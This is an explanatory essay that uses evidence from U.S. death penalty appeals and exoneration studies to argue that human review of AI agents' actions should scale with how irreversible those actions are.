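# Matching human review of AI actions to their irreversibility: evidence from death penalty appeals

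## Why irreversible decisions get more review, in courts and in AI systems

Layered review means that several people or bodies examine the same decision in turn before it takes final effect. It is slow and expensive, so it makes most sense for irreversible decisions. A court that fines the wrong driver can mostly undo the mistake by refunding the money. But if a state executes the wrong person, no later discovery helps that person, so somebody has to find the mistake beforehand.

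For this reason, American law puts a death sentence through more rounds of review than any other criminal judgment. A similar problem now arises in much more ordinary settings with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on files, accounts, software or people. Their actions range from reading a file to sending money or publishing a secret, and somebody has to decide which actions a person should check beforehand and how closely.

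### The idea that death is different

The "death is different" doctrine grew out of Supreme Court cases in the 1970s. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Court struck down the death penalty as states then practised it, largely because juries had no standards for choosing between death and prison. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that death differs from every other criminal punishment "not in degree but in kind" and called it "unique in its total irrevocability." At least 35 states responded by passing new death penalty laws, and the Court decided five cases about them on July 2, 1976.

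In *Woodson v. North Carolina*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. North Carolina had adopted it to deal with the problem of unguided juries. James Woodson had sat in a car as a lookout while other men robbed a shop and one of them shot the cashier dead. He said one of the robbers had forced him to come along, but under the new law that made no difference to his sentence. In the lead opinion, three justices pointed out that when death followed automatically from a guilty verdict, American juries had often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. In Washington, D.C., juries returned first-degree murder convictions in only 12 of 60 such trials between 1953 and 1960.

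The other part is what matters for review. The three justices reasoned that death differs more from life imprisonment than a hundred-year prison term differs from a term of a year or two. They therefore saw "a corresponding difference in the need for reliability" when a court decides that death is the right punishment for a particular person. They meant reliability in the choice of sentence, which can be a mistake even when the defendant is guilty.

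On the same day, in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the Court upheld Georgia's new law, and its reasons show what extra reliability was supposed to involve. Georgia held a separate sentencing hearing after the verdict. The jury could not choose death unless it found, beyond a reasonable doubt, at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances, such as killing for money. Every death sentence then went automatically to the state's highest court, which had to check whether prejudice had influenced the sentence, whether the evidence supported the aggravating circumstance, and whether the sentence was disproportionate to those in similar cases. Stewart described death as "unique in its severity and irrevocability" and treated the automatic appeal as an important further safeguard. In Troy Gregg's appeal, the Georgia court had set aside his death sentences for armed robbery, because juries rarely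 imposed death for that crime, but upheld his death sentence for murder.

The difference in kind between death and prison is less clear than Stewart made it sound, since nobody can give back ten years in prison either. But a state can release a wrongly imprisoned person and pay compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Habeas Corpus* (2024), a legal overview, draws the contrast in those terms, describing a death sentence carried out in error as "beyond any semblance of correction or compensation." That seems the better way to state the doctrine, since it focuses on what can still be repaired.

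A second complication is that death is both the most severe punishment and the least reversible one. The justices never had to say which property justified the additional review. An AI agent's actions often have one property without the other. An email to a customer cannot be unsent, for example, but most such emails do little harm even when they contain a mistake.

The rounds of review do take place, but how much the doctrine changed in practice is disputed. Acker, summarising the five 1976 cases, lists "a heightened standard of reliability" among the principles they established, while VanCleave (2023), in *The Illusion of Heightened Standards in Capital Cases*, argues that the promised rigour has largely not appeared.

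### One death sentence, from trial to clemency

*Alabama's Death Penalty Appeals Process* (2023), a guidebook from the Alabama Attorney General's Office written mainly for victims' families, follows a single case through every stage, assuming the sentence is upheld at each one. The stages come in much the same order in other states.

At trial, a jury first decides whether the prosecution has proved capital murder beyond a reasonable doubt. If so, the jury weighs aggravating circumstances against mitigating ones, such as the defendant's youth or state of mind, in a second phase.

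The direct appeal comes next, and a higher state court must hear it. The judges base their decision on the trial record (the papers, evidence and testimony from the trial) and written arguments by both sides about whether the trial court made an error.

The case then enters state post-conviction review, where the petition goes first to the original trial judge, according to *Death Penalty Appeals Process*, an educational web page from Capital Punishment in Context. At this stage the judge can consider matters outside the trial record, such as claims that the defence lawyer did a poor job, that a juror misbehaved or that the prosecution withheld evidence that could have helped the defence.

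In federal habeas corpus, a federal district judge reviews the case, and a federal court of appeals may review it afterwards. They consider whether the state conviction or sentence violated federal law, using the records of all earlier proceedings and sometimes a new hearing.

Clemency is the last stage. A governor, a board or, for federal prisoners, the president decides whether to grant it, and can consider anything, including doubts about guilt, a plea for mercy or their own opposition to the death penalty.

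Alabama's five-stage sequence includes up to ten possible court reviews between the trial and the governor: three in the direct appeal, four in state post-conviction review and three in federal habeas corpus. Only the first is automatic, and the U.S. Supreme Court turns down most of the petitions it receives. The ten reviews involve only six different courts, because the U.S. Supreme Court appears three times and each of Alabama's two appellate courts appears twice. One of the six is the court that held the trial. Each court also works under legal limits on what it may examine.

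People serving prison terms get less review than people sentenced to death. In Florida, the state Supreme Court reviews death sentences automatically but chooses whether to take a case with a life sentence, according to a flowchart from the State Attorney's Office for the Fourth Judicial Circuit. Most prisoners serve their sentences while the federal courts consider their petitions, but the Congressional Research Service points out that a death sentence is not carried out until federal review is finished. The later rounds of review depend on this delay, because a court could not correct an error it found after the execution.

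### What an AI agent does, and where a person can stop it

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, gives writing and running code, managing files and completing tasks across several applications as examples. A tool call is a single action that an agent requests, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behaviour, so it looks at which tools an agent uses, and in what context, to learn what the agent is doing.

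The word "requests" matters in that definition because the language model inside an agent only produces text. A tool call is text that names a tool and fills in the details, and an ordinary program around the model reads it and carries it out. With an approval gate, the program first shows the request to a person and runs it only if the person allows it. If the person refuses, nothing happens in the outside world, and the agent can try another approach or stop.

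The treasurer of a tennis club might ask an agent to chase unpaid fees and then tidy up the club's files. The agent reads the membership list and the bank statement, finds twelve members with no recorded payment, and drafts a reminder. It then asks to send the twelve emails. Finally, it asks to delete last year's payment records, which look out of date.

Suppose one of the twelve did pay, from her husband's account, and the agent missed it. While the agent is still reading and drafting, this costs almost nothing, since the treasurer can spot the name and take it off the list. Once the email has gone, the member has read that she owes money. The treasurer can apologise, but she has still read it. The deletion is harder to judge, because whether anyone can reverse it depends on whether the club has a backup, and the request to delete may not mention that. (Actions divide more finely than this,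 but the example is enough to show why one level of checking does not suit all four steps.)

The people who build and use the agent decide which actions need human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats how far an agent acts without its user as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The treasurer could require approval for sending and deleting and let the agent read and draft freely.

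How well a gate works also depends on what it shows the reviewer. The treasurer can't catch the mistake if the screen shows only a request to send a reminder to twelve recipients, but she might if it lists their names beside the bank entries. Appeal judges likewise can't catch a mistake by reading the trial record, however carefully, if the evidence that would reveal it was never brought to the trial. This is a large part of the reason for having a later round that considers evidence outside the record.

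### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can let a wrong action through, and a reviewer can stop a right one. The catch rate measures how well a reviewer avoids the first error. It is the probability that the reviewer stops a decision that is in fact wrong, and the miss rate is what remains:

catch rate = P(reviewer stops it, given that it is wrong)

miss rate = 1 − catch rate

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer stops 15 of the wrong requests, a catch rate of 75%, and lets the other five go ahead, a miss rate of 25%. The reviewer also blocks 49 of the 980 good requests, or 5%.

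This reviewer stopped 64 of 1,000 requests, or 6.4%. That figure is the easiest to collect, but on its own it is weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches wrong requests. Someone who stopped 64 requests at random would have the same rate and would catch, on average, about one of the 20 wrong ones. The equivalent figure for courts is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed judgments that a court overturns for any reason. A high reversal rate does not imply a high catch rate.

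Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which decisions were wrong, including those every reviewer missed. This is fairly easy for the tennis club, because the member will write back, but the truth about a murder conviction may come out decades later or never. "Wrong" also has several meanings in a death penalty case. The defendant may be innocent, or guilty but undeserving of death, or guilty and properly sentenced, but after a trial that broke the rules. A court can overturn the sentence even in the last case.

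Stopping a right action does harm, and a reviewer who ignores that harm can catch every wrong action by refusing everything. For irreversible actions, though, wrongly allowing the action is usually worse than wrongly stopping it. When a federal court overturns a sound conviction or sentence, the state usually gets the chance to try the defendant again, according to Capital Punishment in Context. A treasurer who wrongly refuses an email can send it tomorrow. An execution or a deletion without a backup can't be undone. This is the basic argument for leaning towards "stop" when an action is irreversible. The argument is weaker when delay itself does permanent damage, as when a refused payment misses a deadline.

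### Fifty years of records

The courts make a useful test case because states deliberately scaled review to irreversibility, and did so long enough ago that the results are on record. Several reviewers examine the same decision in a known order, and many of them must give reasons for their conclusions. For example, the Alabama Attorney General's Office describes a first appeal that ends in a written opinion addressing each error the defendant has alleged.

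*How The Death Penalty At 50 Is Far More Broken Than We Knew* (2026), published by the criminal justice news organisation The Marshall Project for the fiftieth anniversary of *Gregg*, analysed more than 9,000 death sentences from across the United States. Frank Baumgartner, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, spent years gathering the data with researchers from the Death Penalty Information Center, which also counts the people exonerated from death row since 1973. Collections of AI agents' actions already contain many more cases, but the one Anthropic analysed covers only a few months, and none can yet follow decisions over decades.

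The comparison is imperfect in some ways. A death penalty appeal can take months or years, and a defence lawyer is there to look for mistakes. The treasurer may spend only a few seconds on each request, with nobody arguing the other side. But it is much harder to determine whether a man committed a murder thirty years ago than whether a member has paid her tennis fees.

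## How many death sentences each round of review overturns

In 1991 Joe Biden, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the Columbia law professor James Liebman how often federal courts overturned death sentences. Nobody knew, because the Justice Department's totals did not separate federal reversals from state ones or include the reasons for them.

Liebman, Fagan and West (2000) spent nine years on their study, *A Broken System*. Using published court opinions and a death row census kept by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, they counted 5,760 death sentences that states imposed between 1973 and 1995. By the end of that period, state high courts had decided 4,578 direct appeals and federal courts had finished 599 first habeas corpus cases. Most of the other cases were still awaiting review.

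### Following 100 death sentences

Start with 100 death sentences. State high courts overturned 41% of those they reviewed on direct appeal (1,885 of 4,578), which leaves 59. State post-conviction courts overturned at least 10% of what reached them, or about 6 of the 59, which leaves 53. Federal courts then overturned 40% of the cases they decided (237 of 599), or 21 of the 53. In the end 32 sentences are left standing and courts have overturned 68:

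0.41 + (0.59 × 0.10) + (0.53 × 0.40) ≈ 0.68

The 68% is an estimate that combines three rates, each from a different set of cases, so no real group of 100 prisoners went through review in exactly this way.

The figure of 6 is a minimum. Trial judges decide many post-conviction petitions and almost never publish their decisions, so the researchers asked defence lawyers in each state for every reversal they knew of. This produced 248 reversals from the study period, which is certainly an incomplete list. The researchers then divided by all the sentences that had survived direct appeal, including many that no post-conviction court had yet decided. The missing reversals and the undecided cases both lower the calculated rate. If 30% of the sentences that survived direct appeal were undecided, the post-conviction rate would rise to 13%, but the overall rate would rise only to 70%.

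State judges ordered 2,133 of the 2,370 reversals (90%), mainly because they review every case first. Nearly all of them have to win elections to keep their jobs, which makes it harder to attribute the reversals to judges' dislike of the death penalty.

Liebman and colleagues call the errors behind these reversals "serious error". An error counts only if somebody discovered it and it was of a kind that probably affected the result, and the defence usually had to object at the right time. Courts call other errors harmless and let the sentence stand. The Illinois Supreme Court did this in the case of Anthony Porter because it thought the evidence of guilt was overwhelming. Porter later went free after another man confessed.

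For ordinary criminal cases, the researchers put the figure equivalent to 68% at under 15%, though this is a rough calculation based on assumptions. They assumed that 70% of convicted people appeal and that courts overturn 20% of those convictions, which gives 14%, and added a little for the later stages. They meant these assumptions to err on the high side, since most convictions come from guilty pleas and few people who plead guilty appeal.

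Almost everyone sentenced to death appeals, so it is fairer to compare death sentences with other criminal judgments that were appealed. On direct appeal, state courts overturned 41% of death sentences, against roughly 12 to 20% of the others. The gap is still large, but it has more than one possible explanation. Capital trials may contain more mistakes, partly because they have a second phase in which mistakes can occur, or judges may review cases more closely when a life is at stake. Latzer and Cauthen (2000) favoured closer review as the explanation in *Capital Appeals Revisited*. Liebman, Fagan and West (2000) replied in *Death Matters* that this inference was unjustified and that the opposite might be true.

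### What had gone wrong, and what happened afterwards

The most common reason for a reversal in state post-conviction review was a very bad defence lawyer, often one who had never looked for important evidence (37% of reversals with a known reason). Wrong jury instructions accounted for about 20%, and suppressed evidence that would have helped the defendant for 16%.

Courts reversed death sentences on direct appeal for different reasons. In *A broken system*, a statistical follow-up, Gelman, Liebman and colleagues (2003) examined a random sample of 830 direct-appeal reversals. The most common reason, present in 20% of them, was a faulty finding of an aggravating circumstance. Only one reversal in the sample came from an illegal search or arrest, which is what people usually mean when they complain about murderers getting off on a technicality.

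The original researchers also traced what happened after 301 of the state post-conviction reversals. In 247 of them (82%), the defendant ended up with less than a death sentence, and in the other 54 the defendant received a new death sentence. In 22 of the 247 cases (7% of the 301), a judge or jury cleared the defendant of the capital crime or prosecutors dropped the murder charges. Gelman and colleagues later raised the 7% to 9%, using only reversals from the study period.

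The 82% isn't necessarily the share of these sentences that were wrong, though Liebman and colleagues come close to reading it that way. A retrial takes place years after the crime, and a prosecutor may accept a guilty plea in exchange for a life sentence because witnesses have died or another capital trial costs too much. Such pleas probably account for some of the 82%. The figure also comes from only about a tenth of all reversals. There is some support for applying it to the other reversals, since Gelman and colleagues cite studies of Arizona and Tennessee in which more than 70% of the retrials after direct appeal and federal review also ended in something less than death.

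### Objections to the 68%

Latzer and Cauthen's main complaint was that the 68% figure mixes overturned convictions with overturned sentences. If a court overturns only the sentence, the defendant is still guilty of murder. When they separated the two, they found that courts set aside only about 27% of capital convictions. They concluded that capital trials do an acceptable job of deciding guilt. In their view, the real conflict is over the death penalty itself, which appeal courts favor much less than the juries and trial judges who impose it.

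*Death Matters* answers with a hypothetical. Jones and Williams kill an undercover police officer during a drug deal, and the state executes Jones because knowingly killing an officer is a capital crime. But the jury never saw a statement in which Williams admitted he hadn't told Jones the man was an officer. Jones is guilty of homicide, but not of a capital crime. In a second reply, *Death is the Whole Ball Game*, the same researchers argue that once a court overturns a death sentence, the case is no longer capital, so the system has failed at its main job.

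The reply seems right for studying irreversible decisions, because the irreversible act is the execution, and a mistake about the sentence leads to it as surely as a mistake about guilt. Latzer and Cauthen are right, though, that 68% is not the share of people who were innocent.

The later data also show a more even split between conviction and sentence reversals than Latzer and Cauthen suggested. In the direct-appeal sample, 42% of reversals overturned the finding that the defendant was guilty of murder, 17% overturned only the finding that the murder was a capital one, and 41% overturned only the sentence. At the two later stages, about half overturned the finding of capital murder. If these shares hold for the 100 death sentences above, about 38 of the defendants lost their capital murder conviction at some point. Counting the 17% as sentencing errors instead lowers the number to about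 31, which is closer to Latzer and Cauthen's 27.

Another problem is that courts sometimes overturned sentences because the law had changed. VanGrack (2001), in *Serious Error with "Serious Error"*, points out that the Supreme Court spent much of the 1970s and 1980s approving some state death penalty laws and striking down others. A sentence could be overturned even when the trial judge had followed state law exactly and nobody at the trial had made a mistake in the ordinary sense, as happened under the North Carolina law in *Woodson*.

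Gelman and colleagues excluded the clearest cases, which were sentences imposed under laws that were invalid on their face, and the reversal rates for the three stages were still 41%, 10% and 40%. Some of the problem remains, because this does not exclude reversals in which the Court changed a rule but left the rest of the state's law in place. But the early years don't explain the high rates, since from 1983 to 1995 the combined rate for direct appeal and federal review was between 54% and 69% in every year but one.

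VanGrack also repeats reports from Florida and Utah that the researchers had wrongly labelled some cases as reversals, and complains that outsiders could not get the data to check. Counting a reversal that a higher court later cancelled would be one such mistake. Gelman and colleagues say they counted a reversal only when the highest court with authority at that stage let it stand, and recorded the death sentence as upheld if that court reinstated it.

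The reversal rate depends most on how a study treats unfinished cases. Latzer and Cauthen (2001), in *Another Recount*, compared the reversals with all the cases available for review at each stage, including those the courts had not yet decided, and got 52%. Dividing the 2,370 reversals by the 4,578 decided direct appeals also gives 52%. Gelman and colleagues, who counted 5,826 sentences in their updated data, give two more percentages.

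| Share overturned | Sentences counted | Treatment of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Gelman and colleagues) | All 5,826 imposed | Counted as not overturned |
| 52% (Latzer and Cauthen) | The 4,578 with a decided direct appeal | Counted as not overturned |
| 68% (Liebman and colleagues) | Decided cases at each stage, joined together | Assumed to turn out like decided cases |
| 87% (Gelman and colleagues) | The 46% whose review had finished | Left out |

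The 87% is too high as a forecast because a single reversal ends a sentence's review, while a sentence must pass all three rounds to survive, so the cases that finish early are mostly reversals. The 40% and 52% are too low because they count prisoners who are still waiting as if the courts had approved their sentences. Of the four figures, 68% is the best estimate of how likely a death sentence is to be overturned at some stage, provided that the later federal cases turned out like the first 599.

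Some defendants receive a new death sentence after the first is overturned, so more end up facing execution than the reversal rate alone suggests. If 18% of the 68 do, as in the retrial data, then 44 of the original 100 are under a death sentence at the end. Latzer and Cauthen start from a reversal rate of 52% instead and get 57.

### Where the death penalty is common, so are reversals

Reversal rates vary widely from place to place. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Liebman (2002) summarised a second study, written with Jeffrey Fagan and four others, that tried to explain these differences. The best predictor of a high reversal rate was how many death sentences a state or county imposed per 1,000 homicides.

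Among counties with at least 600 homicides and five death sentences, the ten that used the death penalty most heavily had an average reversal rate of 71%, counting only direct appeal and federal review. They also sent 16 people to death row whom courts later found not guilty. The ten that used it least had an average of 41% and no such cases. In the statistical model for states, raising a state's death-sentencing rate from a quarter of the national average to the average more than tripled its predicted reversal rate.

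Liebman's explanation is that a county that frequently seeks death has to include weaker cases than one that seeks it only for the worst murders. Consistent with this, each additional aggravating factor lowered the chance of reversal in federal review by about 15%. These are correlations, though. Reversals were also more common in states with underfunded courts and in states that caught and imprisoned fewer serious criminals, and the model may not have separated all of these influences.

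If the explanation is even partly right, the number of mistakes reviewers find depends a lot on which cases other people choose to send them. The same should hold for AI agents. If an agent asks to delete only files that are plainly duplicates, its reviewer will have fewer requests to refuse than the reviewer of an agent that asks to delete anything old.

### The record up to 2026

The Columbia data stop in 1995. In a 2026 analysis, the Marshall Project found that courts have thrown out more than a third of the death sentences imposed in the last fifty years and that states have carried out fewer than one in five. Another 8% ended when the prisoner died of other causes. Governors and presidents commuted more than 400, and over 2,000 people are still on death row.

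Most of the difference between "more than a third" and 68% comes from what each figure counts. The newer figure is a share of all sentences, including recent ones that few courts have reviewed, so the right comparison is the 40% in the first row of the table. Even so, that share doesn't seem to have risen after 1995, as one might have expected with more than half of the sentences still under appeal at that point. Deaths, commutations and newer sentences explain some of this. Courts may also have overturned fewer of the pending cases than the 68% estimate assumed, but "more than a third" is too imprecise to show whether they did.

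People executed in 2025 had waited almost 27 years on average, up from 12 years three decades earlier, even though lawmakers spent much of that time trying to limit appeals. A reversal doesn't always end a case. Curtis Flowers faced the death penalty in Mississippi courts six times before prosecutors dropped the charges.

### Reversal rates and catch rates

None of these percentages is a catch rate. Suppose a court reviews 100 death sentences and overturns 40, all of them rightly. If 50 of the 100 were wrong, the court caught 80% of the wrong ones and let 10 through. If 80 were wrong, it caught half and let 40 through. The reversal rate is 40% either way. More generally:

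reversal rate = (share wrong × catch rate) + (share sound × share of sound decisions overturned)

Court records give only the left side of this equation, the reversal rate. The right side has three unknowns (the share of sound decisions is one minus the share of wrong ones), so a change in the reversal rate could come from any of them.

The share of death sentences overturned can depend heavily on who reviews them, as it did in California. Between 1979 and 1986, when Rose Bird was chief justice, the state's Supreme Court overturned 55 of the 66 death sentences it reviewed, or 83%. Voters then removed Bird, and from 1987 to 1995 the court under Malcolm Lucas overturned only 15%. California's trials can't have improved that much so quickly, so at least one of the courts was getting a lot of cases wrong, but we can't tell which from the reversal rates.

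Virginia's Supreme Court overturned 10% of death sentences on direct appeal, while the court in neighbouring North Carolina overturned 61%. Two explanations fit Virginia's low rate equally well. Virginia officials credited careful prosecutors and narrow laws, while Liebman and colleagues wondered whether the state's courts tolerated more error.

The number of sentences overturned also depends on how well lawyers search for errors. According to Liebman's testimony, prisoners with the best-paid lawyers were about 60% more likely than others to win in federal court, other things being equal. Their trials were presumably no worse than anyone else's, so it seems likely that their lawyers found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

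Reversals by later courts give some indication of how many errors earlier courts missed. If every reversal was correct, at least 68 of the 100 sentences were wrong. The state courts overturned 47 of them, so they caught at most 69% of the wrong sentences. Gelman and colleagues found it worrying that federal courts, the last stage of review, still overturned 40% of the sentences that reached them, because the final inspection in a factory should find almost no defects.

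The federal courts have no such check, because no further court routinely reviews the 32 sentences they leave standing. Latzer and Cauthen rightly object to assuming that these contain errors at the same rate as the rest, since the sentences that survive may well be the stronger ones. But some of them are wrong, and the second Columbia study describes four innocent men whose death sentences passed all three rounds.

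## Exonerations, and what happens when the threat of execution is lifted

Unlike a reversal, an exoneration officially clears a convicted person, through an acquittal, a dismissal of charges or a pardon based on innocence. At least 203 people sentenced to death in the United States have been exonerated since 1973, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence* page. That is about one exoneration for every eight executions.

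### The 203 people on the list

The list began as 48 names in a 1993 congressional staff report. It leaves out anyone who still has a conviction related to the crime. When a murder conviction is overturned, prosecutors sometimes offer to release the prisoner in return for a guilty plea to a lesser charge, and anyone who accepts is left off the list, even if innocent. The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Innocence Epidemic* estimates that dozens of innocent people have been left out for this reason.

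A court overturned Jermaine Wright's Delaware conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had withheld evidence. Two years later, he pleaded no contest to second-degree murder so that he could go home. He became the 203rd person on the list of death row exonerations only in July 2026, ten years after his plea, when a judge ordered a certificate of innocence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jermaine “Marlow” Wright, Former Delaware Death Row Prisoner, is 203rd Person Exonerated* (2026).

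People on the list spent an average of 13 years under a death sentence. The full wait from conviction to exoneration can be much longer. The Death Penalty Information Center (2024) calculated that the average wait had roughly tripled in twenty years, reaching 38.7 years for people cleared in 2024. The 2024 average covers only a handful of people, but the wait has been rising since the early 2000s.

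Some of the rise reflects the age of the cases. Nobody exonerated in 1980 could have spent forty years under a modern death sentence. States also now impose fewer than 50 death sentences a year, down from nearly 300 in the 1990s, so there are few new cases that could end in quick exonerations. But if reviewers reliably found mistakes within 15 years, the average wait could not be 38 years, whatever the mix of old and new cases. The Center blames limits on appeals, beginning with a 1996 federal law, and officials who resist credible claims of innocence.

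Official misconduct, such as hiding evidence that would have helped the defence, was a factor in 71% of the exoneration cases and in 18 of the 19 that took thirty years or longer. Hidden evidence plausibly delays exoneration, because a lawyer can't base an appeal on a document they don't know exists. DNA evidence contributed to only about one exoneration in six. Many of the cases had no physical evidence to test, and in others the state lost or contaminated it.

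### Who found the evidence

The Center sorts exonerations by cause and by legal route, so individual cases are the best guide to who found the decisive evidence. In several well-known cases, someone outside the courts found it. Journalism students found it for Anthony Porter, and defence lawyers found undisclosed police records for Glynn Simmons, who had waited 48 years. Thomas's *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* (2018) recounts how a North Carolina commission that investigates claims of innocence found the decisive evidence for Henry McCollum.

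Prosecutors have a larger role in the formal step. Most exonerations end when a prosecutor drops the charges or a court dismisses them, often on the prosecutor's recommendation. In 2024, Philadelphia's district attorney asked a judge to drop the case against Daniel Gwynn. Yet the law professors Jon Gould and Richard Leo, whose work the Death Penalty Information Center cites, found that police and prosecutors were also the largest source of opposition to exonerations. Formal review bodies are a limited alternative in Europe, where they contributed to only 12 of the 144 cases in *European exonerations*.

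This suggests that the rounds of review help innocent people partly by keeping the case open. While the appeals continue, the prisoner is alive and usually has a lawyer, and somebody may find a missing police file.

### Estimating the mistakes that nobody found

The exoneration list shows how many innocent people the system cleared, but gives little indication of how many it sentenced to death. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate that number in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. They used Justice Department records covering all 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, and identified those on the exoneration list.

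| Status at the end of 2004 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Moved to a prison sentence, not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated. This understates the share who were wrongly convicted, for two reasons. First, exonerations took ten years on average, and many of the people still on death row had arrived only a year or two earlier. Second, more than a third of the prisoners had moved to ordinary prison sentences, where people mostly stop looking for mistakes.

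The researchers therefore asked what share of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. They counted an exoneration as "under threat" if the proceedings behind it began while the person was on death row or awaiting a retrial at which prosecutors might seek a death sentence again. Of the 117 exonerations, 107 met this definition, and the proceedings behind the other ten began after the threat had been lifted.

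To answer the question, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies in which patients drop out or the study ends too soon. Here a prisoner "drops out" by leaving death row for any reason other than exoneration, and counts in the denominator only until that day.

A small invented example shows the difference this makes. Out of 100 people on death row, one wins exoneration in the first ten years, and at the end of that time 49 move to life sentences. In the next ten years, one of the remaining 50 wins exoneration. The raw rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. Survival analysis multiplies the chances of going without an exoneration in each period and subtracts the result from one:

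1 − (99/100 × 49/50) ≈ 3%

The extra percentage point comes from assuming that the 49 who left would have been exonerated at the same rate as the 50 who stayed.

With the real data, the estimate for people who remain under threat of execution for 21.4 years is 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). At that rate, about 307 of the 7,482 were innocent, and the system had cleared 117 of them, or 38%, by the end of 2004.

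The weak point is the assumption that people who leave death row resemble those who stay, and Gross and colleagues tested it. They estimated that, 21.4 years after conviction, 2.2% of prisoners have won exoneration under threat, states have executed 24%, and 48% have moved to prison sentences. If nobody in the last two groups would ever have won exoneration, the answer is just 2.2%. Suppose instead that none of the executed prisoners would have done so, but that those moved to prison would have been 1.77 times as likely as the average prisoner. The answer is then 4.1% again:

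2.2% + (1.77 × 2.2% × 0.483) ≈ 4.1%

Gross and colleagues consider a multiplier of two reasonable because courts and governors often spare people whose guilt they doubt. This is plausible, but a multiplier of one lowers the estimate to about 3.3%, so their "at least 4.1%" is a less certain minimum than it sounds. The estimate could also be too low, because some innocent people are never cleared. The calculation treats all 216 prisoners who stayed on death row beyond 21.4 years as guilty, and some of them were probably innocent.

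The researchers think the share of executed people who were innocent is lower than the 4.1% estimate, because doubtful cases tend to leave death row before the execution. At 4.1%, more than 50 of the 1,320 people executed between 1977 and the time of the study would have been innocent. The researchers still call it "all but certain" that several were. So the rounds of review seem to be better at stopping the execution of innocent people than at freeing them.

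### Arguments for a lower rate

Justice Antonin Scalia gave a far lower figure in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), where he put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. The number came from an Oregon prosecutor, Joshua Marquis. It is the number of known exonerations divided by the number of all felony convictions. Gross and colleagues call the claim "silly", and the objection is simple. Nearly all the known exonerations were for murder and rape, while the denominator includes drug possession, burglary and tax evasion. The division also treats every conviction that nobody re-examined as correct. (The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI agent, by dividing the complaints about it by everything it did.)

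A more serious criticism concerns who is on the list. Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018), names four men on it whose innocence he thinks has not been shown. The Florida court that overturned Robert Cox's conviction for lack of evidence still saw a "strong suspicion" that he was the killer. In Steven Smith's case, the Illinois Supreme Court wrote that a not guilty verdict "expresses no view as to a defendant's innocence." A federal appeals court reviewing a later lawsuit by Jay Smith said the withheld evidence had not reduced its confidence in his guilt at all.

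Cassell is right that acquittal is different from innocence, and the list records acquittals. But the estimate would remain substantial even if a fair number of the exonerated prisoners were guilty. Gross and colleagues calculated that the rate would fall to 3.7% if 10% of them were guilty, and to 3.3% if 20% were. The rate falls linearly, so about half the people on the list would have to be guilty to bring it down to 2%.

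Cassell's own estimate is 0.016% to 0.062%, which fits Scalia's figure comfortably. It covers all convictions for violent crime, and the way he builds it explains most of the gap:

- He starts with Michael Risinger's study of people sentenced to death for rape-murders in the 1980s, which put the share who were innocent at 3.3%, with a likely maximum of 5%.
- The 3.3% rests on 11 people whom DNA cleared. Police would now run that test before trial, so Cassell subtracts the 3.3% from the 5% and rounds the remaining 1.7% up to 2%.
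- He divides by four, because in most violent crimes, such as bar fights, nobody disputes who did it. This gives an error rate of 0.5% for trials.
- About 95% of violent-crime convictions come from guilty pleas, for which he calculates an error rate of 0.0066%. The weighted average is 0.031%, and he gives a range from half of that to double.

The last two steps have little to do with death sentences, almost all of which follow jury trials for murders where the killer's identity is often in dispute. Without them, Cassell's figure for capital cases is about 2%, half of what Gross and colleagues found. Even the subtraction for DNA is too large for death sentences in general, since most death row exonerations didn't involve DNA. His rate for guilty pleas depends on the share of known exonerations that came from pleas. He acknowledges that people who pleaded guilty may find it harder to get their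 cases reexamined, and raises the share from 17% to 20% to allow for this, but that increase may be far too small.

Thomas used a different method to estimate a rate of 0.125% to 0.5%, again for felonies in general. Over ten years, 2,005 people claimed innocence before the North Carolina commission, out of roughly 400,000 convicted of felonies in the state. If every claimant were innocent and every innocent person had made a claim, the rate would be 0.5%. Thomas assumed that many of the claimants were lying. The commission had cleared only ten people, but nobody, including Thomas, thinks it found every innocent person.

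These lower estimates are compatible with a much higher rate for death sentences. Gross and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to other crimes. For death sentences, between 2% and 5% seems a fair reading of the evidence.

### What happened when the threat was gone

The most useful result for deciding how much review an action should get is a different number in the same study. Once prisoners no longer faced execution, their rate of exoneration was about 0.13 of the rate for prisoners who did, or roughly one-eighth:

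hazard ratio = exoneration rate without the threat ÷ exoneration rate with the threat = 0.131

The statistical model for this figure compares prisoners at the same time since conviction, and moves each person from one group to the other when the threat ends. The drop is therefore not just due to exoneration becoming less likely as cases age. Because only ten exonerations began after the threat had ended, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.064 to 0.266. Even at the top of the interval, the chance of exoneration fell by almost three-quarters when prisoners left death row.

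Moving a prisoner from death row to a life sentence is the nearest thing to a test of whether matching review to irreversibility makes a difference. The crime and the evidence stay the same, but the punishment is less final, so the prisoner gets less attention from lawyers and courts. It is not a proper experiment, though, because courts and governors don't choose these prisoners at random.

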